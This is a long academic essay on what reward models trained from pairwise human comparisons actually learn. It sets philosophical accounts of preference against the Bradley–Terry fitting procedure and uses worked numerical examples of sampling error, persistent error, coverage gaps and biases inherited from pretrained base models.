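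The behavioral view has other problems. Under it, a preference can hardly explain a choice, since saying that someone chose the vegetarian dish because she preferred it would mean that she chose it because she chose it. Defenders have replied with accounts of causation designed to avoid this, which Beck rejects. People also have preferences about outcomes they can't bring about alone. Suppose two friends must each decide separately whether to go to the café or the station. Both would most like to meet at the café, would next most like to meet at the station, and would least like to miss each other. One friend's choices can reveal that she would rather go to the café if the other is going there, but not that she would rather they both went to the café than both to the station, because she doesn't control where the other goes.

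Rubinstein and Salant use a game of this form to argue that economists can't call an outcome worse for everyone without relying on preferences that choices don't reveal. Schipper (2009) likewise argues, against Gul and Pesendorfer, that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure could reveal. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, restates his view that revealed preference theory is "completely untenable" and that a preference is a person's overall comparative evaluation of the options. His verdict seems too harsh when a developer only needs to predict choices in a tested format, but much fairer when a developer claims that a system gives people what they want.

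### Whether the ideal interpreter brings back a hidden preference

A critic may also object that "the ideal interpretation" is just a hidden true preference under another name. Interpretationists deny that people have an inner list of preferences, but then introduce an interpreter who always knows what those preferences are. Byrne makes a related complaint about Dennett and Davidson. Both reject René Descartes's picture of a mind that its owner sees perfectly, but in Byrne's view they still assume that a mind can be seen perfectly and merely let outside observers see it too.

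One way to test the charge is to imagine two raters who are physically identical, live in identical surroundings and would behave identically in every circumstance. If preferences were hidden in the worrying sense, the two could still have different preferences. Interpretationism rules this out, as Byrne himself observes, because the interpreter would have no basis for treating them differently. If the evidence left one rater's attitude unsettled, the interpreter would have to judge the other's equally unsettled.

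Byrne has further objections. A person might emit rays that confuse anyone who tries to interpret him. Or he might have excellent evidence that nobody is observing him, and senses so sharp that he would notice if anybody did. Observing him would then destroy the belief the interpreter was trying to discover. An ordinary rater can raise a similar problem if she works quickly because she is sure nobody will check her answers, but stops believing this as soon as a researcher sits down beside her.

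Byrne directs these cases at Dennett's interpreter, who has to observe people. Byrne grants that they aren't a problem for Davidson's interpreter, who could work from a written record in another room. But Davidson's interpreter has to learn what a person's words mean, and Byrne finds no argument that guarantees she could do so for every possible speaker. Someone who says very little, for example, may not provide enough evidence.

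Byrne also rejects a weaker claim, that the interpreter may miss some of a person's beliefs but never attributes one the person lacks. Someone who looks at a cup on a table, says that it is there and reaches for it when the tea is ready certainly seems to believe there is a cup, but he might think the cup is an illusion set up to trick him and be playing along so as not to give himself away. To rule this out, the interpreter would have to know what the person would do in other circumstances, and Byrne has already argued that no observer modeled on an ordinary person knows enough about that.

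These objections are strong against the claim that some idealized human being is guaranteed to be right about everyone's mind. They are much weaker against Lewis's version, which needs no actual observer who could be fooled or noticed. Lewis's version is ideal because of its evidence and method, and it doesn't rely on a special power to see a person's preferences and report them.

*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* supports this reply by arguing that there is no principled limit on the evidence an interpreter can use. For example, human eyes can't detect ultraviolet light, but we can use what we know about optics to recognize that bees perceive ultraviolet colors. Once this kind of background knowledge is allowed, there is no obvious place to stop. The interpreter has to explain observable behavior, but any fact may help to explain it. The interpreter's point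 of view matters to the method because interpreting people means looking for reasons that make sense of what they do, but it doesn't follow that preferences are something beyond the physical facts.

*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* addresses the worry that an interpreter will read her own interests into other people. It cites Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a lion that spoke. If this is because lions care about different things, a correct interpretation of the lion should follow the lion's interests, not ours. Likewise, a developer's hope that raters value caution is not evidence that they do.

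This defense gives up the guarantee, which Byrne's opponents wanted, that a suitably placed observer would know what anyone thinks. It keeps a standard that developers can use to compare interpretations, though they can never apply it in full. For example, they can use it by showing the Sydney raters an atlas. Further evidence could overturn the conclusion drawn from that test, but only if it concerned what a rater does or would do, or what produces that behavior.

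### When a reward model would match the ideal interpretation

Now take one rater and a particular set of prompts and responses, and write r_I for her preferences under the ideal interpretation, expressed as a reward function. The following conditions are together enough for a reward model to match r_I on that set:

- The ideal interpretation settles what she prefers among these responses, and a single score can represent it.
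- She has no false or missing beliefs that affect her comparisons.
- Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with r_I as the scores, so they don't depend on position, instructions or tiredness.
- Her preferences stay the same between the comparisons and the model's later use.
- The comparisons are unlimited in number, and they connect all the responses to each prompt, directly or through a chain of other responses.
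- The network can represent r_I, and training finds the scores with the lowest loss.

The reason is simple. Suppose the rater picks a over b with probability p, and the reward model places a above b by a gap of d. The average loss on this pair is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)),

which is smallest when σ(d) = p. The conditions guarantee that p = σ(r_I(a) − r_I(b)), so the best value of d is exactly r_I(a) − r_I(b). The same holds for every pair, and therefore

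r_∞(response) = r_I(response) + a constant for each prompt.

The constants are the arbitrary zero points of the scores. The first Sydney rater doesn't meet the second condition, so a reward model fitted to her choices ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

Some of the conditions can be relaxed. If a rater chooses more consistently than the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so that p = σ(2(r_I(a) − r_I(b))), the fitted reward gaps between responses will be twice those in r_I. The order of the responses stays the same, so best-of-n sampling would still pick the same one. In reinforcement learning, doubling the gaps has the same effect as halving τ, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the developer would have to double τ to compensate. Two errors could also cancel by luck, but the match would break if one of them changed.

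If the raters on a team prefer different things, a single reward function can't match the ideal interpretation of each rater, even if it predicts the team's combined choices perfectly.

A reward model might come close to meeting these conditions for the short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Someone who reads both poems has most of what she needs to decide which one she likes, and a new goldfish poem is fairly similar to the old ones. The conditions are much harder to meet for medical advice or a long computer program, where a rater may like how an answer looks without knowing what would happen if somebody used it.

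## Where the error can enter, with a worked example

A reward model that doesn't match the ideal interpretation may need more data of the same kind, or it may need something else entirely. To tell which, we can take one rater and one set of prompts and responses, and compare the ideal interpretation, r_I, and the learned reward, r̂, with r_∞, the function that unlimited comparisons from the same source would produce. For every response,

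r̂ − r_I = (r̂ − r_∞) + (r_∞ − r_I).

The two differences on the right have different remedies. The first, r̂ − r_∞, is sampling and fitting error. It comes from chance in which comparisons the developer collected and from training that stops short of the best scores, and it tends to shrink as the data grow. The second, r_∞ − r_I, is the persistent error, which unlimited data of the same kind would not remove. Raters' systematic mistakes contribute to it, and so does a network too small to represent the right scores.

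Subtracting one reward function from another makes sense only if they share a zero point and a unit. The zero point drops out if we look only at gaps between two responses to the same prompt. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that noisy choices can carry more information than noiseless ones. If the noise is logistic, the frequency of each choice reveals the size of the reward gap, whereas noiseless choices would reveal only which response has the higher reward. The comparisons therefore set the unit of r_∞, but not the unit of r_I. Even a complete record of which gambles a person would take fixes her utilities only up to an added constant and a positive multiplier, so we have to choose a unit for r_I and keep it fixed.

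### A rater who takes confidence for accuracy

Suppose a rater cares only about accuracy. She catches some errors but also treats a confident tone as a sign that an answer is right. She compares three answers to the same question. A is accurate and hedged, B is wrong and confident, and C is accurate and confident.

Let accuracy be worth 2 in r_I. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but on different scores. She notices only half of the difference in accuracy, so each answer's score starts at half its ideal value. An answer that sounds confident gets another 1.5.

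| Answer | r_I | Bonus for confidence | r_∞ (half of r_I, plus the bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, hedged | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B: wrong, confident | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C: accurate, confident | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

She picks B over A 62 percent of the time, C over B 73 percent, and C over A 82 percent. Unlimited comparisons would recover the scores in the last column, which put B half a point above A. The ideal interpretation puts A two points above B, so the persistent error in A's score relative to B's is −2.5.

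The choice of unit affects the size of that error. If accuracy were worth 1 in r_I instead of 2, the persistent error on the gap between A and B would be −1.5, and the gap between B and C would have no error. But changing the unit would not put A above B in r_∞.

Her choice counts as an error, like the first Sydney rater's, and not as a taste for confident prose, because she would change it if she learned which answer was right.

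Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a general model of which this rater is an instance. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another are

η + β × (difference in value),

where β measures how much attention the rater pays to the difference, and η is a tendency that has nothing to do with value. Xing shows that if η comes from a bonus attached to each response, for instance for a familiar format, then Bradley–Terry scores can represent the choices perfectly. They nevertheless reverse any pair in which the difference in bonus outweighs the difference in value that gets through. Here β is 0.5, so an advantage of 2 for A counts as only 1, and B's bonus is 1.5. If the rater paid closer attention and β rose above 0.75, A would come out ahead.

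There is some evidence that real raters resemble her. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowdworkers' judgments with experts' on responses written to be more or less assertive. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive responses. They were also too hard on the least assertive responses, reporting a higher rate of factual errors in them than in ordinary ones, while the experts found a lower rate.

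The evidence on hedges attached to correct answers, like A, is thinner. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a small study, found that people accepted an AI partner's wrong contributions 59 percent of the time without hedges and 34 percent of the time when the researchers added them, which is a desirable drop. When the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, 13 of them were on correct contributions. Acceptance of correct contributions fell by 18 points overall, but the drop was not statistically significant.

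Reward models show a similar pattern. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers, adding a prefix such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some responses. They argue that an ideal reward model would score correct answers above incorrect ones, whether hedged or not, and hedged wrong answers above unhedged wrong ones. All five models tended to score the unhedged wrong answer higher. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer was hedged.

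This experiment compares r̂ with what raters ought to want, so it measures the total error without dividing it into parts. The raters are not to blame for all of that error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered responses, for example by making them vaguer or adding jargon, and found that four reward models favored the altered versions at rates systematically different from people's.

### What more comparisons do

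Suppose the developer has 20 comparisons of A and B, and the reward model can fit any reward gap between them. The best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the number of times A was preferred divided by the number of times B was. The table shows the errors in this gap for three possible outcomes.

| Times she picked A, out of 20 | Learned gap, r̂(A) − r̂(B) | Sampling error | Persistent error | Total error |
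|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.41 | 0.91 | −2.5 | −1.59 |
| 8 | −0.41 | 0.09 | −2.5 | −2.41 |
| 4 | −1.39 | −0.89 | −2.5 | −3.39 |

In the top row, the two errors partly cancel because the sample happens to be unrepresentative in a helpful direction, and the reward model correctly ranks A above B. In the bottom row, the sample happens to be unrepresentative in a harmful direction, which adds to the persistent error.

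With 20 comparisons, the majority favors A about 9 percent of the time and ties about as often. With 100 comparisons, it favors A about 0.5 percent of the time, and with 2,000, almost never. More data makes the reward model better at predicting this rater but also practically certain to rank A and B in the wrong order.

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons they held back from training, but if those come from the same rater, the check detects only the sampling and fitting error. If the held-back comparisons in this example cover the three pairs equally often, the average loss of r_∞ is about 0.57, the lowest any function could achieve. A model that treated every pair as a coin toss would have a loss of 0.69, and the ideal values 2, 0 and 2, put into the Bradley–Terry formula, would have a loss of 0.91. A developer using this test to choose between reward models would therefore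 reject the ideal values, which correctly represent what the rater wants, in favor of r_∞, which best predicts her choices.

### The closest scores when none fit

For this rater, some set of scores reproduces her choice probabilities exactly. Often no such set exists, as with the traveler choosing resorts, and then it's less obvious what training converges to.

Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss is a case of maximum likelihood estimation, so a general result from statistics applies. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) is the classic source. If the assumed family of models doesn't contain the truth, then under suitable conditions the estimate still converges to the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, called the pseudo-true parameter. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing a book by White, describes this as settling for "the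 best approximation to the truth".

The reason is that the average loss on a pair has two parts. If the rater picks a over b with probability p, and the model predicts q, then

average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the loss of a perfect predictor, and no change in the scores can affect it. The other part,

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. All that training can do is make this part smaller. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the corresponding result for reward modeling: r_∞ minimizes the KL divergence averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data (so when no scores fit exactly, r_∞ can depend on which pairs the raters saw). Bayesian methods don't avoid the problem. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves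 that a Bayesian version of the fit concentrates on the same kind of closest model as the comparisons accumulate.

The scores that best predict a rater's choices can still rank the responses wrongly. Xing gives an example with three responses, X, Y and Z, whose ideal values are 2, 1 and 0, and a rater who usually picks the better response in each pair. Y's advantage over Z is easy to see, so she picks Y over Z 88 percent of the time. X's advantages are harder to see, so she picks X only 60 percent of the time over Y and 60 percent over Z. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for X, 1.11 for Y and 0 for Z. The fitted model ranks Y above X because Y beats Z so often, even though the ideal interpretation and the rater's own majority both favor X.

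Pukdee and colleagues checked the convergence in a simulation with 16 items. They generated one set of choices from known scores and another from choice probabilities that no scores could produce, but for which the same known scores were the closest fit. As the data grew from 128 comparisons to about 131,000, the learned scores approached the known ones equally well in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where the Bradley–Terry model was correct, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points where it was not.

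The misfit in real data can be small. Xing analyzed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from pairs of language models, and rejected the hypothesis that a single set of scores for the 32 models produced the votes. Pooling many voters and prompts might explain this as well as limited attention does. But the best-fitting scores lost only about 0.0034 bits of information per vote.

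A figure like that should give a developer little comfort, because the rater who mistakes confidence for accuracy would show no misfit. The Bradley–Terry model describes her choices perfectly but misrepresents how her preferences lead to them, and a test of how well scores fit choices can't detect that error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of how preferences lead to choices will ever be entirely correct, because a complete one would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. If so, some persistent error is likely almost everywhere, and the main question is whether a slightly wrong model of raters makes the reward function slightly wrong or badly wrong.

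### Which responses the error is counted on

A wrong score does no harm if the response never comes up. Pukdee and colleagues account for this by defining accuracy as the chance that the learned scores and the target scores put two responses from a specified test distribution in the same order. The same reward model can therefore have different accuracies on different distributions.

In the worked example, r_∞ orders B and C correctly and A and B incorrectly. Its accuracy is 90 percent on a test where 90 percent of the pairs are B against C and the rest are A against B, and 10 percent if those proportions are reversed. This kind of distribution shift can happen by accident, for instance if a developer collects comparisons of mostly confident answers and then uses the reward model on a system that hedges.

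Optimization does this systematically because it moves the system toward whatever scores highest. Suppose a system answers the question with A 95 percent of the time and B 5 percent of the time, and never produces C. The developer applies best-of-n sampling with r_∞ as the reward, so there is no sampling error. The user gets A only if all n responses are A, which has probability 0.95^n, and otherwise gets B. The average ideal value is 2 × 0.95^n.

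| n | Chance that the user gets B | Average learned reward | Average ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.03 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.09 | 1.63 |
| 16 | 56% | 1.28 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 96% | 1.48 | 0.075 |

The learned reward rises with each row of the table, while the ideal value falls almost to zero. Before optimization, only one answer in twenty received the mistaken score, so a developer reading a handful of outputs might never have seen one. Reinforcement learning with the penalty weight τ at 0.1 would have a similar effect, raising the share of B from 5 percent to about 89 percent.

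The damage from the error also depends on what else the system can produce. Suppose it gives C 1 percent of the time, B 5 percent and A 94 percent. C has the highest learned reward and is also accurate, so best-of-n picks it whenever it appears. The average ideal value falls from 1.9 at n = 1 to about 0.83 at n = 32, because 32 responses are much more likely to include a B than a C. By n = 256, the responses will probably include at least one C, and the average is back up to about 1.85, even though the reward model still ranks A and B the wrong way round.

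## What a finite set of comparisons leaves open

Sampling error is the part of the total error that exists under every account of preference. Even if a preference is only a pattern of choice, a developer has to estimate that pattern from a limited record of choices.

### How precisely comparisons fix a gap

Suppose a rater is close to indifferent between two responses and compares them n times, each time independently of the last. The share of times she picks the first response has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 0.5/√n. The best-fitting reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, and near an even split it moves by about 0.04 for every percentage point of the share. So

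standard error of the gap ≈ 4 × 0.5/√n = 2/√n,

which is 0.2 at 100 comparisons and 0.02 at 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Lopsided pairs are harder to measure. If she picks the first response 95 percent of the time, the standard error at 100 comparisons is about 0.46, because the size of the gap depends on a handful of exceptions.

When the penalty weight τ in reinforcement learning is 0.1, an error of 0.2 multiplies the odds between two responses by e², or about 7, while an error of 0.02 multiplies them by about 1.2. The amount of data therefore also limits how hard a developer can safely optimize.

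Hardly any developer has 100 comparisons of the same pair of responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, which compared 130 language models in more than 1.7 million pairings, so that each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. Reward modeling compares individual responses, and a typical response is compared only once, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response from random pairings takes on the order of N log N comparisons. For 100,000 responses, that is more than a million, while the dataset would have 50,000. InstructGPT's data was somewhat better because its raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, which put each response in three to eight pairs, but all of those pairs came from one ranking by one person.

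With a single comparison, the Bradley–Terry loss has no finite solution, because raising the winner's score further above the loser's always improves the fit slightly. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 proof that finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however one splits the items into two groups, each group contains an item that beat one in the other. The usual remedy is regularization, a penalty on large scores, which works much like a prior belief that the gaps between scores are small.

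The penalty can then matter more than the data. Suppose a developer assumes beforehand that gaps follow a normal distribution centered on zero. If its standard deviation is 1, one win produces a gap of about 0.40, so the model predicts that the rater would pick the winner again 60 percent of the time. If the standard deviation is 3, the same win produces a gap of about 1.56 and a prediction of 83 percent, though the rater's single choice gives no reason to prefer either figure.

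### Coverage

Even very many comparisons can leave some differences between scores undetermined. If raters compare a with b and c with d, but never compare items across the two pairs, the data determine the difference within each pair, but the difference between a and c could take any value. Fang and colleagues state the general condition that the scores have a unique solution, apart from the arbitrary zero, only if the comparisons connect all the items. A chain of comparisons is enough to connect them, though errors build up along it. With 100 near-even comparisons at each link, the standard error is 0.2 across one link and about 0.63 across ten.

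By this strict standard, almost every answer a reward model scores is outside its coverage, because a language model can give far more answers to a prompt than raters have compared. The reward model scores the rest by their features, so how well it scores them depends on whether the comparisons varied the features that distinguish one answer from another.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows how badly this can go even when the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Its case is abstract, with four possible responses, but suppose that one feature is a joke and another is a worked example. The rater dislikes jokes, with a weight of −1, and slightly likes examples, with a weight of 0.1. The developer collects n comparisons. All but one compare a response that has a joke and an example with a response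 that has only a joke. The last compares the joke-only response with one that has neither.

The n − 1 comparisons measure the weight on examples very well but provide no information about jokes, since both responses contain one. The developer can learn about jokes only from the one remaining comparison, in which the rater has a 27 percent chance of picking the response with the joke despite disliking it. If that happens, the best-fitting weight on jokes is as large as the model's limits allow.

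| Response | Actual reward | Learned reward if the rater picks the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Joke and example | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| Joke only | −1.0 | about 1.4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Example only | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

A system that picks the response with the highest learned reward now gives the joke with the example, which is one point worse than the best response. Zhu and colleagues prove that the system's expected loss in this case is at least 0.1, however large n is.

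They also prove that the maximum-likelihood reward converges to the truth, which sounds like a contradiction. The explanation is the way the theorem measures error. It weights the error on each feature by how often the comparisons tested that feature:

squared error = ((n − 1)/n) × (error on examples)² + (1/n) × (error on jokes)².

The error on jokes stays at about 2.4, but its contribution to the total shrinks toward zero as n grows. Convergence in this sense means that the reward model gets better at predicting comparisons like the ones it was trained on. A system that can produce any response may produce ones that those comparisons didn't cover.

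Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic method, in which the developer finds all the weights that are reasonably compatible with the data and judges each option by the weights least favorable to it. "Example only" depends on a weight that the data determine well, so its worst case is close to its actual value. Both responses with jokes have very bad worst cases, so the system avoids them. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features, and developers can only approximate the method for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty InstructGPT's developers used for drifting from the starting model has some of the same effect.

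Pessimism makes the system safer but doesn't make the reward model a better interpretation of the rater. The system would avoid jokes just as firmly for a rater who loved them. To learn whether a rater likes jokes, a developer has to include jokes in the comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues note that one could deliberately look for the pairs that past comparisons cover worst. This needn't take many comparisons. If 11 of the comparisons had set the joke against the plain response, the chance of a majority for the joke would have been about 5 percent.

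If the source sometimes produces the missing comparisons, a larger sample from it fills a gap like this one. If it never produces them, even r_∞ depends only on the training procedure there, and the error belongs to the persistent part.

### What fills the gaps

A reward model scores every response, including those the comparison data don't cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the model's extrapolation beyond labeled data as "learned rather than observed". Many functions fit the comparisons equally well, and a training procedure's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them rather than others.

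GPT-4's answer about the South African president, which the rater preferred to "Jacob Zuma", was a full sentence with the right name and a note of caution. Suppose that many comparisons of this kind establish a gap of 3 points, and that these three features always appear together. The data then determine only the sum of the three contributions. All 3 points could come from the name, or all from the caution. These two explanations give opposite results for a new pair of full-sentence answers, one with the right name and no caution, the other with the wrong name and a caution. The first explanation puts the correct answer 3 points ahead, and the second puts it 3 points behind.

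Regularization picks one of these explanations. If the network represents the three features equally strongly, a penalty on squared weights selects equal weights from all those that add up to the required gap. Each feature then contributes 1 point, and the two new answers tie. If the network instead represents caution three times as strongly as the other two features, the same penalty gives caution about 2.45 of the 3 points and the others about 0.27 each, so the wrong but cautious answer wins by about 2.2. The comparisons and the training rule are the same in both cases, so the different results come from the network's features, which it gets mostly from pretraining.

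It would be hard to explain how reward models work at all without a head start like the one pretraining gives them. Sun and colleagues prove that a network can learn a reward that varies smoothly with the features, but their error bound falls only as n^(−s/(s + d)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the amount of data, d is the number of features and s measures smoothness. With 4,096 features and s at 4, a million times more data lowers this factor by just over 1 percent. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so real reward models may do far better, but smoothness alone wouldn't explain why. Zhu and colleagues observe that the features of meaningful text usually occupy a much smaller space than their number suggests, and pretraining gives them this structure.

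### Values from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether starting from a pretrained language model also gives a reward model preferences. They took ten leading public reward models, each built on a model from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma family. They gave each reward model 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them asking about the worst thing instead, and recorded its score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

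The Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", higher. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The underlying language models already showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words before reward-model training.

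Public reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed with training. On one data set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never closed. When they varied the amount of data from another set, they needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000, although that team's method was designed to preserve the base model's language abilities and may have preserved its values too.

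The same pattern seems to hold for systems trained with reward models. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) tested each combination of two base models, two feedback data sets and two training algorithms. Christian and colleagues report its finding that differences between the base models were largest at the start and later shrank but did not disappear.

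If two reward models trained on the same comparisons disagree about love and freedom, at most one of them can be right about any given rater, provided the ideal interpretation of that rater settles the question. So at least one model has diverged, and the raters didn't cause the divergence. One-word answers are a narrow test, and few people ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever. But because people rarely ask such questions, comparison data probably contain little about them, and the base model's influence would be expected to last longest there.

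Pretraining can also correct the labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained reward models without human labels. Their algorithm has a pretrained language model label pairs of responses. It searches for a set of labels in which each label is predictable from the others and none contradict each other, as they would if a were ranked above b in one label and below b in another. On Alpaca, a collection of chatbot answers, models trained on these labels agreed with the majority verdict of four people substantially more often than models trained on a single human label per pair.

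A single human label is a noisy guide to what most people would say. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. If they shared a view and departed from it independently and equally often, each departed from it about 16 percent of the time. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing might well predict the shared view more reliably than a single rater does.

Wen and colleagues also built a reward model this way from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. A third reward model did the scoring, so any errors it made affect this comparison. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) found that a reward model trained on self-generated labels was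 71.3 to 75.4 percent accurate on NormBank, a collection of judgments about social norms. This was close to the result with human labels.

All of these tests measure agreement with other people's judgments. The 16 percent of cases where a rater disagrees with the majority may be mistakes, but some may reflect her own taste. Wen and colleagues showed this problem using an invented preference for any poem that mentions the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because nothing a pretrained model has learned about good poems favors mentioning the sun. A few hundred comparisons from someone with that preference would have revealed it.

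Pretraining plays a role much like Lewis's principle of humanity, which an interpreter uses to choose among interpretations that fit equally well. The way people talk about being misled is some evidence that the first Sydney rater wants the right capital, and a model pretrained on such talk can use that evidence. But Lewis's presumption is about what would be intelligible in a person who has led this particular life, while the base model's comes from whatever text its developer collected and is the same for every rater. Llama and Gemma are a fairly literal case of Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's worry that charitable interpreters with different outlooks would interpret Karla differently.

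More comparisons weaken the base model's influence, whether or not that influence was helping. This is good for the lover of sun poems but bad for the first Sydney rater, since her labels are biased and enough of them will outweigh whatever the base model had learned about Australia.

### Other kinds of evidence

In the South African case, thousands more comparisons with the same three features bundled together would shrink the standard error without settling the explanation. It would help to separate the features, or to ask the rater why she chose that answer. If she says that Zuma was no longer president, the name probably accounts for most of the 3 points. People are sometimes wrong about their own reasons, so an interpreter would treat her remark as one more piece of behavior to explain, and would also look at what she does elsewhere, such as whether she checks names before relying on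 them.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that evidence about a person's behavior will never be enough by itself, because people care about far more than they ever get to show. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to demonstrate it. A system that has correctly learned every value he has shown could still assign any value at all to the scorpion. He calls this the value generalization problem.

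His solution is to infer values from other values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values health and a scorpion threatens it. On his account, the value of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the other outcomes x that o affects.

Here r(o) is what o is worth to the person in itself. Impact(o, x) is how much better the person expects things to go with respect to x if o happens than if it doesn't.

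His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her, avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 30 to 10 percent. The vaccination is then worth −1 − (−3), or 2, even if she attaches no value to the injection itself. If she hears that this year's vaccine is a poor match and lowers the risk only to 25 percent, its value drops to 0.5. A function that stored only "vaccination: 2" couldn't be used to predict this change, or to infer that she would rather not sit next to a coughing colleague. De Font-Reaulx blames the habit of representing values as a bare utility function, which records how much a person values something but not why. A reward model's score has the same limitation.

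De Font-Reaulx also doubts that statistical prediction can fill in the missing values. It works for recommending music, but he thinks it must fail for outcomes without precedent. That seems too strong for a reward model built on a pretrained language model. People write down their reasons as well as their likes, and a model that has learned from those reasons may extend them to new cases. Whether it does so reliably is an empirical question, and he offers a proposal but no experiment.

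Inference between values can also go wrong. If Miriam's employer required the vaccination, her getting it reveals little about her attitude to flu. Some values also rest on mistakes, as the first Sydney rater's choice did. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man who values smoking only because he believes it is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether a system should help him smoke.

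## Wrong assumptions about how raters choose

The first Sydney rater wants the right capital but picks the wrong one. An interpreter's principles allow for mistakes, so she can make sense of this choice. A standard reward model has only the Bradley–Terry formula in place of those principles.

### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

The formula treats every choice of the worse response as a random error. It assumes that errors become rarer as the difference in quality between the responses grows, and that a response's length, tone or place on the screen never makes raters more likely to pick it by mistake. It also assumes that errors are independent of one another, so they average out over many comparisons.

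A false belief has a different effect. By the first Sydney rater's own standards, the Canberra answer is 2 points better, so the formula predicts that she will pick Sydney 12 percent of the time, but she picks it 77 percent of the time. Asking her again doesn't help while she still holds the belief, and neither does asking other people who share it.

The assumption that people make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is larger is also doubtful. A wrong dose makes a medical answer much worse, but a rater may find it harder to spot than a typo. If raters mostly miss the wrong dose, they will choose almost evenly between the safe answer and the dangerous one. Training will then give the two answers nearly equal scores, because under the formula an even split means the difference hardly matters.

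### How much a wrong rater model matters

In three papers between 2020 and 2022, Anca Dragan of UC Berkeley and several colleagues studied, mostly in simulation, how much damage a wrong rater model does when a robot infers what a person wants from what the person does. The usual rater model in that field is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × reward). With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards multiplied by β.

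Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

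Suppose the flashy packet is either 2 points better for her than the plain one or 2 points worse, and the robot initially considers the two equally likely. If she had seen both packets, she would buy the flashy one 88 percent of the time in the first case and 12 percent in the second, so her purchase would make the robot 88 percent confident that she prefers it. But if she saw only the flashy packet, she would have bought it in either case, and the robot can't infer from the purchase which packet she prefers.

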